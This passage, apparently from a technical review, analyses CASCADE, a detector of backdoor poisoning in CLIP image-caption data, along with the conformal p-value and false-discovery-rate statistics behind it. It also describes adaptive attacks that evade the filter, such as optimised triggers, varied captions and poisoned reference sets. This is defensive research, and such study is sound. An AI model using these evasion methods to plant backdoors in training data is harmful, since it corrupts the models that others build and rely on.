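The AUROC figures don't show whether the reference set is exchangeable with the remaining poison, because they measure only ranking. If every clean caption in the example with the 52 percent miss rate scores above 1, then every clean caption scores above every poisoned one, and the AUROC is exactly 1. At ε = 0.05, the test still misses 52 percent of the poison.

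Conversely, contamination of the reference set can invalidate the p-values while hardly changing the order of the scores. If many of the reference captions are clean and about unrelated things, they add a similar amount to every caption's average similarity, so the order stays nearly the same. This would also explain why contamination does less harm to the ranking with 400 reference pairs than with 50, since the average over 320 clean captions varies less than the average over 40. But if 320 of 400 reference pairs are clean and the assumptions of the second example hold, CASCADE at ε = 0.05 clears only 20 of every 321 clean pairs that reach Stage II, about 6 percent. The paper's AUROC at that level of contamination is still above 0.98 for seven attacks.

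To test the guarantee and separate the two problems, Chen and colleagues could count the poisoned pairs that Stage II clears at a fixed ε with each of three reference sets of 100 pairs from the same poisoned dataset:

- 100 poisoned pairs drawn at random from those that Stage I does not admit as clean;
- the 100 poisoned pairs with the largest gaps, passing over any clean ones;
- the 100 pairs that CASCADE actually selects.

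With the random set, the average miss rate among the remaining poisoned pairs that reach Stage II should be close to ε. Selection would explain any excess with the second set, and impurity would explain the difference between the second and third sets. Testing ε at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 would be enough to see a pattern.

The experiment needs more than one run, because at ε = 0.05 even a perfectly representative set of 100 gives a miss rate above about 9 percent one time in twenty. The random set can be redrawn for each run, but the other two sets require poisoning a new random choice of pictures each time. None of this involves training a CLIP model, so the experiment takes little compute.

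### Varied captions and several targets

An attacker who knows how CASCADE works can try to make the poison less uniform. Chen and colleagues tested three such attacks. All three use a trigger designed to bring the altered pictures closer to the target class, which shrinks the gap that Stage I measures. Two also vary the captions, either by rephrasing the usual templates or by using separately written descriptions of the target.

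| Attack | AUROC | False positives at full detection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine standard attacks | 0.9867 | 5.79% | 80.37% | 0.12% |
| Adapted trigger, usual captions | 0.9577 | 8.76% | 90.26% | 8.49% |
| Adapted trigger, rephrased captions | 0.9475 | 10.99% | 82.43% | 9.60% |
| Adapted trigger, separate descriptions | 0.9385 | 11.38% | 78.69% | 11.03% |

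CASCADE still removes most of the attack's effect, and accuracy stays above 57 percent. Varying the captions reduces CASCADE's effectiveness less than the adapted trigger does, and it also weakens the attack when no defense is used. Chen and colleagues attribute this weakening to a less consistent poisoning signal.

It is less clear why 8 to 11 percent of the attacks still succeed after filtering. The obvious explanation is that some poison got past CASCADE, but, as with BadCLIP, the optimised trigger might fool even a model that never saw any poison, and the paper gives no figure for such a model. It also gives no purity for the adapted attacks. If the poisoned pairs no longer have the largest gaps, loosely captioned clean pairs will replace them in the reference set, and the arguments from purity and representativeness will both fail.

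Varied captions do not by themselves violate exchangeability. If the attacker drew every caption at random from a large and varied stock, a random sample of them would still be a valid reference set. Variety matters because it gives the selection more differences in wording to act on, and those differences can affect both the gap and the score. Carlini and Terzis got this variety by reusing dataset captions that mentioned the target.

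With several targets, the reference set also has to contain each target in the right proportion. CASCADE ranks pairs well in this case. With bananas, aeroplanes and volcanoes as simultaneous targets, the AUROC was between 0.982 and 0.995 over seven attacks, including 0.987 for an attack designed for several targets. (BadCLIP is a puzzle here. Its AUROC is 0.936 with bananas as the only target, 0.993 with volcanoes and 0.990 with all three, which sits badly with the conclusion in the paper that the choice of target hardly matters.)

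CASCADE can again rank captions well and still miss much of the poison. Suppose each target accounts for a third of the poison, but the reference set contains 80 banana captions, 16 about aeroplanes and 4 about volcanoes. Let captions about the same target have a similarity of 0.9, captions about different targets 0.6, and a clean caption and a poisoned one 0.5. The scores are then about 0.16 for bananas, 0.35 for aeroplanes, 0.39 for volcanoes and 0.50 for clean captions. Clean captions score highest, so the AUROC is 1. But only the four volcano captions in the reference set score as high as a volcano caption under test, so at ε = 0.05 CASCADE clears every volcano caption and misses a third of the poison.

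A defender could guard against this by grouping the reference captions by subject and ranking each caption only within the group it is closest to. A volcano caption would then be ranked against only four reference captions, so its p-value could not fall below 1/5 and it would stay flagged. With so few examples, any clean caption that landed in that group would stay flagged too. Grouping would not help if the reference set had no captions for a target.

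### How many poisoned pairs may remain

Even if Assumption 1 held exactly, a 5 percent limit on misses would let 825 of 16,500 poisoned pairs through, well above the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used. Bansal and colleagues reached success rates above 99 percent for three attacks with 1,500 poisoned pairs. As with language models, the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned pairs in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the strength of the backdoor stayed about the same. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened only once the dataset grew beyond a million pairs.

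The defender can choose a smaller ε, but with 100 reference pairs it cannot usefully go below 1/101, where the limit on expected misses is about 163 pairs. Lowering that limit to 75 requires an ε of about 0.0045 and therefore at least 219 reference pairs, and purity falls as the set grows. A smaller ε also makes impurity more harmful. At ε = 0.01, CASCADE clears a caption only if it scores above every reference caption, so under the assumptions used above, three clean captions in the reference set would leave three quarters of the clean pairs in Stage II flagged.

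The counts from other experiments may overstate the risk for the training that Chen and colleagues used. They report detecting 98.23 percent of the poison from ISSBA, an attack whose trigger varies from picture to picture, which leaves about 290 poisoned pairs undetected. But the attack success rate was zero after training on the filtered data, and the result for WaNet was similar. Carlini and Terzis trained their models from scratch, whereas Chen and colleagues probably fine-tuned an existing one, at a learning rate 200 times lower. The pairs that escape detection may also be less effective than typical ones at creating the backdoor. Or the detection and training experiments may have used different cut-offs, in which case fewer than 290 poisoned pairs remained when training began.

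## From one pair to a whole dataset: controlling the false discovery rate

A defender who filters CC3M has to judge about 3.3 million pairs. At the 0.5 percent poisoning rate that Chen and colleagues use, 16,500 of them are poisoned and 3,283,500 are clean. CASCADE's average false-positive rate at full detection is 5.79 percent, so at that setting it flags about 190,100 clean pairs along with the 16,500 poisoned ones. Clean pairs then make up 190,100 of 206,600 flagged pairs, or 92 percent. If a share π of the dataset is poisoned and a detector catches a share d of the poison with a false-positive rate of f, then

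$$\text{clean share of the flagged pairs} = \frac{(1-\pi) f}{(1-\pi) f + \pi d}.$$

To lower the false discovery rate to 10 percent while still catching every poisoned example, the defender would need a false-positive rate of about 0.056 percent, roughly a hundredth of CASCADE's.

Full detection can mean flagging many clean pairs, though, because the best-hidden poisoned pair sets the cut-off. For BadNets, CASCADE flags 3.54 percent of the clean pairs at full detection, and 88 percent of the flagged pairs are clean. But its AUROC is 0.9999, so on average only 0.01 percent of clean pairs rank above a poisoned one. A cut-off that catches 90 percent of the poisoned pairs therefore flags at most 0.1 percent of the clean ones. If it flagged more, each missed poisoned pair would have more than 0.1 percent of the clean pairs above it, and because a tenth of the poisoned pairs are missed, the average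 would exceed 0.01 percent. This cut-off flags 14,850 poisoned pairs and at most 3,284 clean ones, so the clean share of flagged pairs falls from 88 percent to at most 18 percent.

Chen and colleagues report that the area under CASCADE's precision-recall curve approaches 1 across all attacks. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poison caught. This is plausible for the seven attacks with an AUROC of 0.9999, but it doesn't fit their figures for BadCLIP, where the AUROC is 0.9358 and the false-positive rate at full detection is 15.44 percent. The most favourable ranking consistent with both numbers puts 58 percent of the poison above every clean pair and the rest just below the top 15.44 percent of clean pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, that gives an area of about 0.6. Perhaps the curves leave out BadCLIP, or come from a sample with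 a larger share of poison.

How much the clean share of the flagged pairs matters depends on what the defender does with them. Discarding 190,000 clean pairs out of 3.3 million does little harm, and the models that Chen and colleagues trained on CASCADE's filtered data lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. But someone who checks the flagged pairs by hand would read more than a dozen for every poisoned one, and a defender who blocks the websites they came from would mostly block sites that supplied no poisoned pairs.

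### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) chooses the cut-off from the p-values. To test m pairs at a target FDR of α, the defender sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k pairs with the smallest p-values.

Here is an example with ten pairs, 99 reference pairs and α = 0.10.

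| k | k-th smallest p-value | Limit αk/m | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no |

The largest k that passes is 5, so BH flags the first five pairs. That includes the third, although its p-value is over its own limit.

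The limits come from a simple estimate. With valid p-values, a fixed cut-off of t flags at most tm clean pairs on average. At t = 0.05 that is half a pair out of ten, and since five pairs have p-values that small, the estimated clean share is 0.5/5, or 10 percent. BH loosens the cut-off as far as it can while this estimate stays at or below α. For conformal p-values, Marandon and colleagues point out that the same rule needs only counts. The defender moves the cut-off down through the scores and stops at the lowest one for which

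$$\frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+\#\{\text{reference scores at or above the cut-off}\}}{\#\{\text{test scores at or above the cut-off}\}} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

In the example, four reference scores and five test scores lie at or above the cut-off, which gives (10/100) × (5/5) = 0.10.

When the p-values meet the conditions discussed below, BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α, where π₀ is the share of tested pairs that are clean. If the dataset contains no poison, every flagged pair is a false discovery, so with α = 0.10 BH flags nothing at least 90 percent of the time. If many tested pairs are anomalous, π₀α is well below α and BH is stricter than it needs to be. Storey's correction estimates π₀ and raises α to compensate, and Bates and colleagues prove that it still controls the FDR with conformal p-values. If 0.5 percent of the pairs are poisoned, the correction could at best raise α from 0.10 to 0.1005.

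BH does not limit the miss rate. It also helps little when the null is that a pair is poisoned, as in CASCADE, where rejecting the null clears the pair. BH would then limit the share of poison among the cleared pairs, but that share is only 0.5 percent even if the defender clears the whole dataset.

### How a shared reference set links the p-values

BH's estimate assumes a fixed cut-off, but BH uses the p-values to choose its cut-off. Whether the FDR bound still holds depends on how the p-values vary together. Conformal p-values are not independent, because they are all computed from the same reference scores. If those scores happen to be low, every test pair gets a smaller p-value than it should.

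The smallest case has one reference pair and two clean test pairs. A test pair gets p = 1/2 if it outscores the reference pair and p = 1 if it doesn't. Both test pairs get p = 1/2 when the reference pair scores lowest of the three, which has probability 1/3. If the p-values were independent, both would be 1/2 with probability 1/4.

If there are n reference pairs and no ties, counting the possible orderings shows that the p-values of two clean pairs are distributed as if the second were a copy of the first with probability 1/(n+2) and independent of it otherwise. Their correlation is therefore 1/(n+2), and Bates and colleagues show that it keeps this value when the same function transforms both p-values.

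With 100 reference pairs, the correlation is just under 0.01. This is small, but it affects every pair of tests, so its effect accumulates. With n reference pairs, the variance of a sum of m clean p-values is 1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2) times what it would be under independence. This factor is about 4 when there are three times as many test pairs as reference pairs.

Fisher's combination test rejects clean batches too often when the p-values share a reference set. It tests whether a whole batch is clean by adding up −2 log p over the batch and comparing the total with its distribution for independent p-values. Bates and colleagues calculate its error rate when the reference set and the batch are both large and all the test examples are clean. At a nominal level of 5 percent, the test wrongly rejects 20.5 percent of the time when the batch is three times the size of the reference set, and the rate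 approaches 50 percent as that ratio grows. At a ratio of three, the error rate is above 71.7 percent for one reference set in ten. With 2,000 reference pairs and the whole of CC3M under test, the same formula gives an average error rate of about 48 percent. A corrected critical value brings the error rate back to the nominal level.

### Why BH still works

BH still controls the false discovery rate under this dependence because the p-values have *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). This means that for every clean pair i, the probability of any increasing event never falls as pair i's p-value rises. An event is increasing if raising p-values can never undo it. For example, "BH flags at most 20 pairs" is increasing because larger p-values can never lengthen the list.

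Exchangeability gives conformal p-values this property. Suppose we know that three reference pairs and a clean pair i have the scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but not which pair has which score. If pair i has 0.9, its p-value is 1/4 and the reference scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If it has 0.3, its p-value is 1 and the reference scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Another test pair that scores 0.6 has p = 2/4 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. In general, a larger p-value for pair i means that it has a lower score from the combined set and the reference pairs have higher ones, so every other p-value stays the same or rises.

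Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values are PRDS when the clean test pairs are independent of each other and of the reference pairs. They then apply a theorem that Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001, according to which BH controls the FDR for valid PRDS p-values. The proof of that theorem is short. Let R be the number of pairs that BH flags, and write q_k for the limit αk/m. When R = k, BH flags pair i exactly if its p-value is at most q_k, and pair i then makes up 1/k of the flagged pairs. The contribution of a clean pair i to the FDR is therefore

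$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{k}\Pr(p_i\le q_k,\ R=k)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Pr(R=k\mid p_i\le q_k),$$

because a valid p-value is at most q_k with probability at most αk/m. (Limits too small for any p-value to reach contribute nothing.) Each probability on the right can be split in two:

$$\Pr(R=k\mid p_i\le q_k)=\Pr(R\le k\mid p_i\le q_k)-\Pr(R\le k-1\mid p_i\le q_k).$$

The event R ≤ k − 1 is increasing, so under PRDS its probability does not go up if we condition on the stricter p_i ≤ q_{k−1} instead. Making that replacement in each subtracted term can only increase the sum, and it makes the subtracted term equal to the leading term of the previous step. Everything then cancels except the last leading term, which is at most 1. Each clean pair therefore contributes at most α/m, and all the clean pairs together contribute at most π₀α. Deng and Fu note in *The Randomized BH* that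 PRDS has to hold only at the m limits that BH uses.

Some of the repairs for broken exchangeability in the earlier sections may produce p-values that lack PRDS. Full conformal p-values, which come from scoring every example against all the others, generally lack it, as do cross-conformal p-values. Marandon and colleagues say it is unclear whether BH controls the FDR for either kind. A defender who uses them has valid tests for single pairs but no proven FDR bound for the list.

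The e-BH method avoids the issue by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expectation is at most 1 if the pair is clean, so a large one is evidence of poison. The method flags the k pairs with the largest e-values, for the largest k at which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk). In CC3M with α = 0.10, flagging 16,500 pairs would require each of them to have an e-value of at least 2,000. Lee and Ren (2024) explain in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* that e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence, but that its FDR is often far below the target, so it detects less than it could. They raise the e-values using partial knowledge of how the e-values depend on each other, which a defender facing an unknown attack may not have.

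### Scores that learn from the suspect data

The proof by Bates and colleagues treats the scoring rule as fixed before the test. AdaDetect, the method by Marandon and colleagues that trains a classifier to tell some of the clean examples from a mixed pool, needs a more general result because its scores depend on all the data. Write Y₁, ..., Yₙ for the clean references and X₁, ..., Xₘ for the tested pairs, with H₀ the clean ones among them and H₁ the poisoned ones. Marandon and colleagues assume that

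$$(Y_1,\dots,Y_n,\;X_i : i\in H_0)\ \text{is exchangeable conditional on}\ (X_i : i\in H_1).$$

They also restrict the scoring rule g. Let Z₁, ..., Z_k be the references set aside for training, and let Z_{k+1}, ..., Z_{n+m} be the remaining references together with all the tested pairs. For every permutation σ of the indices in this second group, the rule must satisfy

$$g\big(z;(Z_1,\dots,Z_k),(Z_{\sigma(k+1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n+m)})\big)=g\big(z;(Z_1,\dots,Z_k),(Z_{k+1},\dots,Z_{n+m})\big).$$

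If there are also no tied scores, the p-values are PRDS and BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α, no matter how poor the classifier is.

The conditional assumption can fail even when every individual p-value is valid. An attacker might copy a clean image from the dataset, add a trigger and a false caption, and leave the original in place. Anyone who knows the poisoned pairs can then pick out the original, because it has a near-duplicate among them and the reference pairs don't. The assumption therefore fails, and the proof of the FDR bound no longer applies. This problem doesn't arise if the attacker overwrites the original, as in the attacks that Chen and colleagues consider.

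The assumption does allow the clean pairs to depend on each other symmetrically. Marandon and colleagues give an example in which every measurement contains the same random component, as one faulty processing step might brighten every image in a collection. In their simulations, BH with Storey's correction exceeded its target at high correlations when it used p-values computed from the known distribution of a single clean measurement. AdaDetect with the same correction stayed within the target because a component common to all the examples cancels when their scores are ranked.

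These conditions also help choose between the two repairs for RPP. If the preliminary model trains on the reference and suspect images in the same way, reordering them doesn't change the scoring rule, apart from training randomness that is independent of their order. BH then controls the FDR, provided the images satisfy the assumption. With cross-fitting, each image is ranked by a model trained on other images under test but not on the references. Each image's p-value is valid, but neither PRDS proof covers the whole set of p-values.

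Learning from the suspect data can greatly improve detection. Marandon and colleagues show that a score is optimal if it is an increasing function of the probability that a tested example is anomalous given its features. A flexible classifier trained with cross-entropy loss approximates such a function, even though its pool is mostly clean. But when poison makes up 0.5 percent of the data or less, the classifier has few anomalous examples to learn from, and the theory doesn't guarantee it will find them in a dataset of realistic size.

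### How many reference pairs BH needs

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n+1). If BH flags R pairs, their p-values are all at most αR/m, so BH can flag R pairs only if

$$n+1\;\ge\;\frac{m}{\alpha R}.$$

For CC3M at an FDR of 10 percent, flagging 16,500 pairs takes about 2,000 reference pairs, since 3,300,000/(0.10 × 16,500) = 2,000. Flagging 250 pairs takes 132,000 reference pairs. The defender needs more clean data when the poison is rarer, and the attacker chooses how rare it is. Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor with 300 pairs, and BH could flag that many only with about 110,000 reference pairs.

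These are bare minimums. With 1,999 references, BH can flag 16,500 pairs only if every one of them outscores the whole reference set. If one reference pair scores above the cut-off, the number of pairs BH needs to flag doubles to 33,000. If 0.05 percent of clean pairs score above most of the poison, a set of 1,999 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one of them. A reference set ten times the minimum is safer, because BH can then flag the same 16,500 pairs even if about ten references score above the cut-off. Marandon and colleagues recommend using as many reference examples as test examples where possible, which for CC3M would mean verifying another 3.3 million clean pairs.

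Screening the dataset first doesn't reduce the requirement. Suppose an initial filter keeps all of the poison and the most suspicious 1 percent of the clean pairs. To preserve exchangeability, the defender must put the reference pairs through the same filter, which keeps about 1 percent of them. At 0.5 percent poison, about 49,300 pairs remain under test, or 1.5 percent of the dataset. The ratio of test pairs to reference pairs therefore rises by about half, and so does the minimum number of flagged pairs. Dividing the dataset into batches doesn't help either if the poison is spread evenly among them.

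### Random p-values for small reference sets

With too few references, BH flags nothing, even if the score separates the poison perfectly. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, study randomised p-values as a way around this limit. If A reference scores lie above the test score, with no ties, the ordinary p-value is (A + 1)/(n + 1). The randomised version is (A + U)/(n + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each test. A pair that outscores every reference can then get any p-value between 0 and 1/(n + 1). Deng and Fu prove that these p-values are valid and PRDS if the references and clean test examples are exchangeable given the anomalous ones, so BH still controls the FDR. A version of the rule also handles ties.

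The gain can be tiny. Suppose the defender of CC3M has 999 references, and 15,000 pairs outscore all of them. Ordinary BH at 10 percent needs 33,000 such pairs, so it flags nothing, assuming that no lower cut-off qualifies. By Deng and Fu's formulas, randomised BH flags at least one pair with probability

$$\frac{\alpha (n+1)\times 15{,}000}{m}=\frac{0.10\times 1{,}000\times 15{,}000}{3{,}300{,}000}\approx 0.45,$$

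but it flags fewer than two pairs on average. Which pairs it flags is a matter of luck, since all 15,000 had the same ordinary p-value.

Deng and Fu show that giving the smallest random numbers to the pairs with the highest scores breaks the FDR guarantee. They simulated 1,000 tests, half of them of anomalous examples, with 19 references and a target FDR of 5 percent. With independent random numbers, the FDR was about 2.5 percent. With the numbers sorted by score, it was 31 percent in one setting and 36 percent in another. Both methods flagged the same number of examples, averaging 1.6 in the first setting and 2.0 in the second. The anomalous examples all had nearly the same high score, but a few typical ones scored even higher. Sorting gave those few the smallest p-values, so BH flagged them. A poisoned dataset could easily look like this, with near-identical poisoned captions and some very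 odd clean pairs that score higher.

Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation doesn't generally replace a larger reference set. It removes the lower limit on the p-value, but it adds no information about how rare the highest clean scores are.

### Guarantees for one particular reference set

BH's guarantee is an average over reference sets, as is the guarantee for a single test. In an ordinary split test, as in RPP, the false-positive rate varies between reference sets according to a Beta distribution. With 100 references and a cut-off of 0.05, the distribution is Beta(5, 96). RPP has Beta(6, 95) because it rounds in the other direction. The mean of Beta(5, 96) is just under 5 percent, but for one reference set in twenty the rate is about 9 percent or higher.

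The relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(n × cut-off), so small cut-offs need much larger reference sets, and BH uses very small cut-offs when poison is rare. Bates and colleagues remark that even with 1,600 references, a test at 0.01 may well have a true false positive rate above 0.015.

For CC3M, the share of flagged pairs that are clean can far exceed the 10 percent target even when the FDR, which is the average share, is below it. Suppose all 16,500 poisoned pairs outscore all 1,999 references, which is just enough for BH at 10 percent to flag them. BH then also flags every clean pair above the highest reference score. On average there are about 1,640 of these, and the FDR is about 8 percent. But their number depends on that single reference score, so it varies widely. For one reference set in twenty, there are more than 4,900, and over 23 percent of the flagged pairs are clean. With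 20,000 references, the share exceeded for one set in twenty falls to about 15 percent.

Bates and colleagues construct *calibration-conditional* p-values for defenders who want a guarantee for the reference set they have. The defender chooses a small probability δ, and for all but a share δ of reference sets, the false-positive rate with that set is at most t at every cut-off t simultaneously.

A pair whose ordinary p-value is i/(n + 1) has outscored the i-th highest reference score. The true share of clean pairs above that reference score is unknown. It averages i/(n + 1) over reference sets but may be larger for the set in hand. Without ties, the n shares, one for each reference score, have the same joint distribution as n independent uniform random numbers in sorted order, whatever the dataset or scoring function. Bates and colleagues can therefore calculate limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ ... ≤ bₙ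 such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no share exceeds its limit. The defender reports b_i instead of i/(n + 1).

The adjusted p-values are larger, so the test loses power. With 1,000 references and δ = 0.1, an ordinary p-value of 25/1,001, or about 0.025, becomes 0.0377, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. This adjustment is still far better for BH than a correction of constant size, such as the one Xian and colleagues use, which would add about 0.039 to every p-value. With only 100 references, the smallest adjusted value is about 0.045 and the next is 0.058, so a test at 0.05 flags only the pairs that outscore every reference. Its average false-positive rate is then 1 percent instead of 5.

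Once the reference set is fixed, the p-values of independent test pairs are independent, so there is no need to prove PRDS separately. For at least a share 1 − δ of reference sets, applying BH to the adjusted p-values keeps the FDR for that set at or below the target. This requires the pairs to be independent, not just exchangeable.

The adjustment also raises the minimum number of references that BH needs by a factor of about 4.6 when δ = 0.1, because the smallest adjusted p-value is then 1 − δ^(2/n), or about 4.6/n. The table gives the minimum reference set sizes for CC3M at an FDR of 10 percent.

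| Pairs to flag | References needed, ordinary p-values | References needed, adjusted p-values (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,500 | 2,000 | 9,200 |
| 1,500 | 22,000 | 101,000 |
| 300 | 110,000 | 507,000 |
| 250 | 132,000 | 608,000 |

To flag just 250 pairs with a guarantee that holds for nine reference sets in ten, a defender would need a clean collection nearly a fifth the size of CC3M.

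## Poison inside a clean reference set

A defender who needs 100,000 or more reference pairs for BH cannot check them all carefully, so some poisoned pairs will probably get into the clean reference set. This usually makes the test more conservative. The limit on false positives still holds, but the test may find no poison.

In the first example, a suspect pair scoring 0.86 outscored all 19 references and got a p-value of 1/20. If one of the 19 were instead a poisoned pair scoring 0.90, the p-value would be 2/20. A high-scoring poisoned reference adds one to the count for each test pair that scores below it, which raises the p-values of clean and poisoned test pairs alike.

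### The coupling argument

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) outlines a proof that the test stays valid. In particle physics, the paper's field, traces of the signal can leak into the sample meant to contain only background. The proof assumes that, for every value s, a contaminant is at least as likely as a clean example to score above s.

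The proof builds two imaginary reference sets, one clean and one contaminated, from the same random numbers. For each position, we draw a number u between 0 and 1. The clean set gets the score below which a share u of clean scores fall, and the contaminated set gets the corresponding score from the mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Under the premise, the contaminated set's score is never lower than the clean set's. The contaminated set therefore has at least as many scores above any test score, so its p-value is at least as large. Since the clean set's p-value is at most t with probability at most t, the same is true of the contaminated set's.

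In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky with 5 percent contamination, a cut-off of 0.05 flagged only about 0.9 percent of background examples. The test was similarly conservative on real data in image experiments by Bashari and colleagues.

Exchangeability also limits how much poison such a test can find. Suppose a share η of the reference pairs are poisoned and are typical of the poison under test. A new pair drawn from the same mixture is exchangeable with the references, so it gets a p-value of at most t with probability at most t. If f is the false-positive rate and d the share of poison that the test flags, then

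$$(1-\eta)f+\eta d\le t,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d\le\frac{t}{\eta}.$$

With 5 percent contamination in the reference set and a cut-off of 0.01, no score can detect more than 20 percent of the poison, and false positives lower that limit further. Bashari and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent at the same settings. If the outliers in their reference sets were typical of those under test, that rate limits detection to about 12 percent of the outliers.

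### Contaminants with low scores

The coupling argument fails if contaminants score lower than clean pairs. An attacker might design them that way, or the detector might simply be bad at recognising a particular attack. The damage to the false-positive rate is limited, though. If n₀ of the n reference pairs are clean and exchangeable with a clean test pair, the worst case is that every contaminant scores below the test pair and adds nothing to the count. Comparing that p-value with the one from the n₀ clean references alone gives

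$$\Pr(p\le t)\le t\,\frac{n+1}{n_0+1}.$$

With 95 clean references and five low-scoring contaminants, a cut-off of 0.05 flags 5.2 percent of clean pairs. Doubling that rate would take about as many contaminants as clean references.

Overwriting chosen references does more harm than adding new ones, because the attacker can also remove the highest clean scores. Each overwritten reference can lower a p-value by 1/(n+1). If an attacker replaces the five highest-scoring of 100 clean references with low-scoring pairs, a cut-off of 0.05 flags 9.9 percent of clean pairs. With 1,999 references, replacing only the highest-scoring one doubles the chance that a clean pair gets the smallest possible p-value.

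Araz and Spannowsky add that the coupling argument fails if the score is trained on contaminated data. A detector that learns what normal data look like from a set containing poison may give similar poison a low score and miss it. The bound above still applies if that training set is separate from the reference and test pairs, because clean references then remain exchangeable with clean test pairs.

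### One poisoned pair among 1,999 references

Power falls much more abruptly when the defender uses BH. Suppose 5,000 of a dataset's one million pairs are poisoned, and all 5,000 score above every clean reference. The defender has 1,999 references and a target FDR of 10 percent.

If the references are all clean, every poisoned pair gets a p-value of 1/2,000. BH flags pairs with p-values that small only if there are at least 5,000 of them, and the poisoned pairs alone are enough. On average, about 500 of the 995,000 clean pairs also score above the highest reference, so BH flags about 5,500 pairs in total.

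If a poisoned pair with the median score among poisoned pairs replaces one reference, half of the poisoned test pairs score above it and keep a p-value of 1/2,000, while the other half get 2/2,000.

| Reference set | p-value | Flags BH needs | Pairs with p-values that small |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1/2,000 | 5,000 | about 5,500 |
| One poisoned pair | 1/2,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 to 3,000 |
| One poisoned pair | 2/2,000 | 10,000 | about 5,500 |

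With the poisoned reference, neither cut-off has enough pairs, so BH flags nothing. BH could flag pairs at the smaller p-value only if 2,500 clean pairs outscored the contaminant, which has a less than 1 percent chance of happening. Only about 500 are expected to outscore even the highest clean reference. Flags at larger p-values are even less likely. The score separates the poison as well as before, and the FDR is still controlled because an empty list contains no false discoveries.

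A defender could easily end up with such a reference. About ten of 1,999 pairs drawn at random from this dataset would be poisoned. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of those, one remains on average, and the chance that at least one remains is about 63 percent. A reviewer who catches 99 in 100 still leaves at least one about 10 percent of the time.

Enlarging the reference set dilutes a single contaminant, but not if the extra references come from an equally contaminated source. With a very large reference set, BH estimates the clean share of flagged pairs as

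$$\frac{(1-\eta)f+\eta d}{(1-\pi)f+\pi d},$$

where π is the poisoned share of the dataset under test. Even if no clean pair reaches the cut-off, so that f is zero, this equals η/π. BH flags something only if its estimate is at most α, which requires

$$\eta\le\alpha\pi.$$

At a target FDR of 10 percent, the poisoned fraction of the reference set must therefore be at most a tenth of the dataset's. If 0.5 percent of the dataset is poisoned, the limit is one poisoned reference in 2,000, and at the 0.01 percent rate of Carlini and Terzis's attack it is one in 100,000. Untested pairs from the suspect dataset can't serve as a clean reference set for BH, because their poisoned fraction η equals the dataset's fraction π.

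### Trimming, with and without labels

Bashari and colleagues' Naive-Trim removes the highest-scoring references without checking them to clean the reference set, which pushed its false-positive rate above the target. The size of the excess at 5 percent contamination suggests that about half of the trimmed images were ordinary. Trimming by score would be harmless if the score separated outliers perfectly, but the defender cannot assume that it does.

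Their alternative, Label-Trim, has someone label only the m highest-scoring references, which are the most likely to be outliers. It removes the confirmed outliers and keeps the rest, however odd they look. Every clean reference therefore stays in the set, so the bound for low-scoring contaminants also covers this method. If ten of 1,999 references are poisoned, Label-Trim can raise the false-positive rate by at most a factor of 2,000/1,990, or about half a percent of its value. The bound holds even if the defender uses the labels to decide when to stop checking.

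In the example with one poisoned reference, a single label is enough, because the poisoned reference has the highest score and the reviewer checks it first and removes it. The smallest p-value is then 1/1,999, and BH needs 5,003 flags, which it almost always gets from the 5,000 poisoned pairs and the few hundred clean ones above the highest reference. A defender who starts with 1,999 unchecked pairs from the dataset could label the 20 highest-scoring, expect to find about ten poisoned, and usually recover the ability to detect the rest. Without perfect separation, the reviewer will miss some poisoned references with lower scores, but these do less damage because they don't affect the p-values of pairs that score above them.

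Bashari and colleagues tested these methods on nine datasets, including the six image collections and "shuttle", a standard table of sensor readings on which the outliers in the reference set mostly scored higher than the normal examples. Leaving the outliers in the reference set could reduce power substantially. Label-Trim recovered some of that power without inflating the error rate as Naive-Trim did.

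The reviewer's labels have to be correct, because mistaking the highest-scoring clean reference pair for poison and removing it is trimming by score again. In the example, this mistake would double the expected number of false flags to about 1,000, or one in six of the flagged pairs, well above the 10 percent target. When the reviewer is in doubt, leaving the pair in is safer because it reduces the test's power but keeps the test valid.

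### A small trusted set and a large doubtful one

Some defenders have a few references they trust fully and many more that they don't. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, propose a method for combining them, called GESPI. They designed it mainly for synthetic data, such as images from a generative model, but it also accepts a contaminated collection. The defender chooses a level α and an extra allowance ε, then computes one p-value against the trusted set and another against the two sets pooled. GESPI flags a pair if

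$$p_{\text{trusted}}\le\alpha\quad\text{or}\quad\left(p_{\text{pooled}}\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ p_{\text{trusted}}\le\alpha+\varepsilon\right).$$

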